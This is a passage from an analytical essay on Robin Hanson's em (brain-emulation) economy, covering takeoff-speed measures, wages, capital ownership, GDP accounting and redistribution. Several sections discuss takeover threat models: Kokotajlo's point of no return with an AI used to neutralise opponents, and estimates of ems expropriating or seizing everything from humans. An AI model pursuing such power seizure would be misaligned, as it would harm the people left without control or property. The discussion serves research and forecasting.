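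Hanson thinks foom needs a series of unlikely conditions. A project must find one extremely powerful innovation and stop rivals from using it while the project grows. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he writes that it is quite rare for advances to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long.

Ems would probably meet two of these conditions. The first working em would be a lumpy advance, because the last missing piece turns a failed copy into a complete worker. It would also improve abilities broadly, because it could do nearly any kind of mental work. Hanson's argument for shared growth therefore depends more on the remaining condition, secrecy, for ems than for ordinary software. A project with thousands of microscopes and warehouses of computers would be hard to hide, but rivals who knew about it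 would still need time to catch up.

A head start matters far more in a fast-growing economy. Suppose one project starts six months before an equal rival, and both then grow at the same rate. If they double every month, the leader is always 64 times as large as its rival. If they double every year, it is 1.4 times as large, and at today's growth rate it is only 2% larger. So the faster an em economy grows, the less likely its growth is to stay evenly spread.

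The leader would still be small at first. If it controlled enough computers for ems to do the work of 1.8 million people, its workforce would have to double every month for about 11 months to match the rest of the world's workers. Throughout that time it would have to buy chips, power and machinery from the economy it was overtaking. Hanson's expectation of shared growth is reasonable if those suppliers sell to everyone, but much less secure if one government seizes the computers or the chip plants.

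The table applies the three measures to the three forecasts. The first row counts from the point when ems can compete in well-paid jobs. The last entry in that row assumes that the number of ems grows only as computers get cheaper.

| Measure | Doubling every month | Doubling every year or two | Growth near today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock | 21 months, moderate | 21 to 42 years, slow | About 40 years, slow |
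| Christiano's test | Slow only if the transition lasts about eight years or more | Slow if it lasts about three years or more | No one-year doubling to test |
| Hanson's contrast: size of a project with a six-month lead, compared with its rival | 64 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 1.02 times |

### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring output

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that output is the wrong measure of takeoff speed. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before or after growth speeds up.

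AI could shift the balance of power before it speeds up world economic growth. To speed up growth, machines have to be cheap enough to take over many ordinary jobs, but a single very capable AI that cost $1 million a day could be worth having as the power behind a political faction. New factories and products also take years to affect world output, whereas a coup or a war can be over sooner. Kokotajlo gives the historical example of European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output did not grow much faster until the nineteenth century. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and the conquests took two centuries, but it does show that power can change hands without unusually fast growth.

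Kokotajlo also describes a takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though people have already lost control. A government gathers the country's computers and trains an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The first ems might cost about as much, at $8,000 to $40,000 an hour. But an em is no better at politics than the person it was copied from, whom a government could hire for far less. For ems to cause a similar loss of control, their owner would need many of them, or very fast ones. A ruler might pay well above market wages for thousands of copies of one loyal officer.

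Even a large first wave of ems would barely show in economic statistics. The 400,000 ems that existing chips could support at $200 an hour would earn about $700 billion a year, or 0.6% of world output. Since each would cost about as much as the people it replaced, output would rise by less than that.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of different AIs, widespread alarm about the risk, many competing projects, and a world that new technology has already made strange. There would be little variety among ems if employers copied a few excellent workers millions of times. Alarm would be more widespread if emulated mice and monkeys came years before emulated humans. The number of projects would depend on the same leads and secrets as in Hanson's contrast.

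One reply is that output is concrete and people already measure it, while nobody can date a point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he suggests the market value of leading AI projects as a better indicator than output. A second reply is that there are many more ways to be useful than ways to seize power, so growth should speed up before the point of no return. Kokotajlo doubts this too. He guesses that machines would have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and he finds it plausible that by then they could also do enough to cause a point of no return.

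This second reply is stronger for ems than for AI. AI might learn persuasion or hacking long before it could run a warehouse, but an em has its original's political and practical skills from the start. Any gap between power and growth would therefore have to come from the cost of ems, the time it takes to build things, or their owners' choices. Output is still the right measure of how fast an em economy grows, but it is a poor early sign of who will control that economy, especially if ems start from a tiny share and double every month.

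### Which kinds of slow are possible

An economy that doubled every month could confidently be called slow only in the sense that individual minds might stay close to human level for a while. It could pass Christiano's test after a transition of eight years or more, but it would then need to save a great deal of energy, or find energy beyond the Earth, to reach the monthly pace. By Bostrom's timescales, the takeoff would be moderate unless the first ems remained too expensive to use for many years.

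A doubling every year or two could be slow by all these measures, but only if ems started out expensive, replaced people over at least three years, and spread among many owners before any one owner had much of a lead. If computers were already cheap when the first working em was made, even this slower-growing economy could begin with a sudden jump in the number of workers, and the takeoff by Bostrom's measure could take years or less instead of decades.

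## What unemulated people would live through

To a kilo-em, which lives through about 83 years in a calendar month, an economy that doubles every month seems to grow by about 0.8% a year, which is slower than growth today. The change may seem gentle to the em but not to the human it was copied from, who experiences the whole doubling in a single month. Courts, parliaments and schools also run at human speed.

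If the economy doubled every month, it would go through twelve doublings in a year. At the industrial era's pace of 15 years per doubling, the same growth takes 180 years. In 1846, 180 years before 2026, no country had a general old-age pension, unemployment insurance or an antitrust law. Governments invented all of these in response to industrial growth, often decades after people first needed them.

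Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, and the first monthly pensions arrived in January 1940, 53 months later. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 21-fold in that time. If it doubled every month, Hanson's entire em era would begin and end before the first pension arrived. The American government moved much faster in spring 2020, when it sent out its first pandemic payments within three weeks of authorising them, partly because the tax office already had many people's bank details. A legislature could probably get money to people during an em era if the law and the list of recipients already existed, but it could hardly work out who owns a copied mind in a few weeks.

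Courts would have trouble serving both people and ems. If each side had 30 days to reply, an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 82 years. Em judges could work faster, but a trial that lasted three months for them would take about two hours of human time, and no person could follow it. Change would be much easier to live with if the economy doubled only once a year. Twelve doublings would then take about as long as a child spends at school, and voters would have several elections in which to respond.

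Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that his book says little about people because "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan called this bizarre in his rejoinder on Econlib. By Hanson's own account, people become rich and idle almost overnight, and Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of politics and religion. Nearly everyone could lose their job in an em era of a year or two, though most of Caplan's questions would take longer to answer.

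### Wages

In Hanson's 2001 growth model, wages rise with output per person while people do the work, and then fall with computer prices. With his figures, wages then fall at a continuous rate of 35% a year, or 29% from one year to the next.

The turn is less sharp in the version where machines take over job by job. There, wages are proportional to

output per person × share of jobs that people do

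In Hanson's four-year example, people's share of jobs falls to a third of what it was while output per person grows 2.2-fold, so wages end up about a quarter lower. Wages can keep rising in this model only if people always have a job left where their advantage over machines is much greater than in the jobs machines have already taken, and ems would leave few jobs like that.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone, while those with different skills raise natives' total pay. A fixed supply of land makes the outlook worse. If land earns 5% of income and technology improves only the machines, wages rise only when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Most machines are much poorer substitutes for people than that, but an em with a good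 body might not be. As substitution becomes perfect, wages fall towards zero.

Customers who insist on a human could reverse the decline in wages. If people keep 5% of the work, wages in Hanson's model rise with output again, but from a share only a fifth as large as before. If the share fell all at once, output growth of 31% a year would restore the old wage in five to six years.

All these paths start when a machine worker costs as much as a person. With a hardware overhang, wages would drop immediately to the cost of an em, at least in jobs an em could do, rather than declining over several years.

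### Two households

Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would quickly have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. This wealth would be divided very unequally between people who own something and people who don't.

Suppose two households each earn $60,000 a year in wages. One has no savings, and the other has $500,000 in a fund that owns shares in every company. The second household spends 3% of its wealth each year and reinvests the rest of the return, as households do in Hanson's model with a discount rate of 3%, so its wealth grows as fast as the economy. Output doubles every 18 months and wages halve every two years.

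| Years after wages start to fall | Wage of each household | Saver's spending from the fund | Saver's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $38,000 | $68,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $95,000 | $110,000 |
| 6 | $7,500 | $240,000 | $247,500 |

Even the household with half a million dollars is worse off for more than two and a half years, unless it spends its savings faster at first. After that it becomes rich. By year six, the household without savings has lost seven-eighths of its income, even though the economy is 16 times as large.

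If the economy doubled every month, a very small stake would be enough. A fund of $1,000 that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $4 million after a year. But anyone who bought in a month late would end up with half as much, so a government that planned to hand out shares would need to do it early.

People would also have one advantage over fast ems as investors, because they would experience less time while waiting for a return. A person would wait one year for twelve doublings, while an em running a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years before getting the same return. An em could shorten its subjective wait by slowing down, and Hanson expects ems to retire to slower speeds after a career of perhaps a subjective century.

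Many people have nothing to invest. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no stocks. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in housing, which is a bad hedge because a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Hanson told Gizmodo that most people would need assets other than their ability to work, and that those without them "may or may not get charity". In the interview with Klein, he advised making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance. Insurers would also have to hold assets that would keep their value, since suburban mortgages might be worth little just when everybody claimed.

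### Who would own the machines

Most recent work on full automation by AI concludes that ownership would matter more than wages. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that wealthy households, including those with few skills, can gain from automation even when their labour income falls. In its model, changing how much of the income from automation goes to domestic owners has little effect on production.

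Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation can finance itself. At first, part of the investment comes from workers' savings. Past a point they call breakaway, the income from machines is enough to finance more machines. Total labour income can then shrink while pay in the few surviving jobs holds steady or rises, so a high average wage would be poor evidence that workers as a whole were doing well. Companies would also have less reason to sell shares to small savers. Trammell already sees a move in that direction, with private firms' share of American corporate capital rising from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

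Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey the proposed remedies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or at the income from it, would reduce inequality for long. Such policies include giving everyone a stake in the machines, or paying a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. They also point out that it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreigners or autonomous machines collect the profits. The same would be true of ems that owned property. Even if people owned everything at the start, Hanson's retirees would stay rich only if people kept their share.

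*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a country where the owners live, such as the United States, needs almost the opposite policy from one that pays owners abroad, such as Britain. If a state promises a universal income without taxing enough to fund it, its debt grows faster than its economy.

Taxing capital would be harder in a fast-growing economy because investors could move it to another country sooner by building there instead. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. Trammell calculates that if all new investment goes to the other country, the stock there doubles in about a decade at a return of 5% a year, and in less than a year at 100%. If the economy doubled every month, the same reasoning gives about 18 days. A capital tax would therefore have to apply almost everywhere at once.

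The tax could be tiny. One per cent of world output is now about $140 a year for each person alive. After six doublings of output it would be about $9,000, and after twelve, more than $500,000. Six doublings would take six months at Hanson's pace, but six years if output doubled yearly. Slower growth would therefore give governments more time but less money to hand out in the meantime. The $9,000 would help people only if the economy made things they wanted to buy.

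### What the output would consist of

Hanson expects an em economy to make mostly computers, energy and other things that ems need to exist. How much of this counts as world product depends on whether the law treats ems as persons or as equipment. Suppose an em city sells $100 billion worth of goods a year: $40 billion of power, cooling and repairs for the ems, $50 billion of new computers and factories, and $10 billion of goods for unemulated people. If ems are persons, the $40 billion is household consumption, like food and rent, and the city's product is $100 billion. If ems are equipment, the $40 billion is a cost of production, which national accounts leave out, and the product is $60 billion. A law that freed the ems would therefore raise measured output by two-thirds, even if the city made the same goods and unemulated people still consumed $10 billion of them.

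The growth rate would be just as poor a guide to that $10 billion, because, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* points out, it weights each good by its share of spending. If 90% of spending went on goods for ems, whose output doubled every month, and 10% on human goods, whose output grew 3% a year, measured output would double about every 34 days, though someone who saw only the human goods would hardly notice.

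Statisticians also adjust for quality. The American price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, but buyers did not spend three-quarters less. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the index tracks the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer, which few people in 2018 would have wanted. A dollar spent on computers in 2018 therefore counted as about four times as much real output as in 2005. In an em economy, where computers could make up most of the output, this adjustment would affect almost all measured output.

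The choice of prices matters even more. Suppose computers start at a tenth of all spending, their number rises 100-fold, their price falls 100-fold, and nothing else changes. Output then grows 10.9-fold measured at the old prices, but by 11% at the new ones. The usual method, which updates prices along the way, gives growth of about 58%. In a separate essay on GDP, Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could therefore bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

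World product could therefore double every month and still benefit people much less than that rate suggests. Their wealth would buy enormous amounts of computing and probably a great many manufactured goods, but there still wouldn't be enough beachfront land for everyone to have a house on it. Human owners could use more of the factories to make things they wanted, but each factory they diverted from making machines would slow the growth that was making them rich.

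### Retirement or expropriation

By then people would own a great deal and produce almost nothing. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that ems would treat them as retirees. Workers today don't rob retirees, partly because they have ties to them and partly because robbing them would threaten the laws and markets everyone relies on. Ems that also planned to retire would have a similar reason not to rob people.

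In his review on Econlib, Caplan answers that even a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each em generation adds up to about 40% per human year, because ems live through so many generations in that time. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and Caplan asked again whether the calculation was wrong.

The arithmetic is right only if there are about 100 generations a year. If n generations each carry an independent 0.5% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. At a thousand times human speed, each of those 100 generations would last only ten subjective years.

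| Length of an em generation | Generations in a calendar year | Risk over one year | Risk over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row uses the length of career that Hanson gave Klein.

Independence is also doubtful, because Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the same few hundred people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that these people turn out to be hostile as ems, in which case each generation has a 10% chance of seizing everything. Otherwise, they are never a threat. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the cumulative risk after 100 generations is only 5%, because a long peace is evidence that the ems are peaceful.

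The risk could also grow. Caplan argues in his Econlib summary that ems would develop a separate identity and their own social networks within a few generations. If the risk started at 0.5% and rose by half a percentage point each generation, the cumulative risk over ten generations would be 24%.

Generations may be the wrong unit for this risk. Among people, children replace parents and may not feel bound by their promises, but an employer of ems can start every day's staff from the same file, with the same memories of human friends and family. Most of Hanson's ems are copies that run for only a few hours. But ems that keep running spend a lifetime among other ems in one month, and an hour on the phone with a human relative takes up six weeks of their time, so the personal ties that Hanson mentions look weak for the fastest workers. If the danger depended instead on how many robots ems controlled,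 it would make more sense to count doublings. Twelve doublings a year, each with a 0.5% risk, would give an annual risk of about 6%.

Caplan does not believe the 40% himself. He expects employers to copy docile workers, and he wrote in Econlib (2016) that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind. He and Hanson disagreed there about how bad that would be. On a scale from 0 to 10, Hanson gave a future that reaches the em stage a 5, and a 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan said their extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole is worth a huge amount.

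Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* defends a hope close to Hanson's, but about AI. The other 49 states could take Alaska's property, which is worth about a trillion dollars. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everybody else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1917, industrial output fell by 80%.

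In Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer objects that machines could target only those who do no useful work. Assadi replies that any machine might become obsolete and then be a target itself. He admits that he doesn't know whether AIs would want to retire. In Hanson's scenario ems do retire, and slow retired ems would be almost as defenceless as people, so the argument is stronger for ems than for AI.

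Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely when a separate and far more powerful society appears suddenly, as the British did in Tasmania, and least likely when the two sides have had time to mix. A change spread over decades would give them time to mix, but Hanson's five-year transition might not.

Ems could also take much of what people own without taking all of it. In an economy that doubled every month, a one-time 90% levy on human wealth would set the owners back a little over three months, provided they could reinvest the rest.
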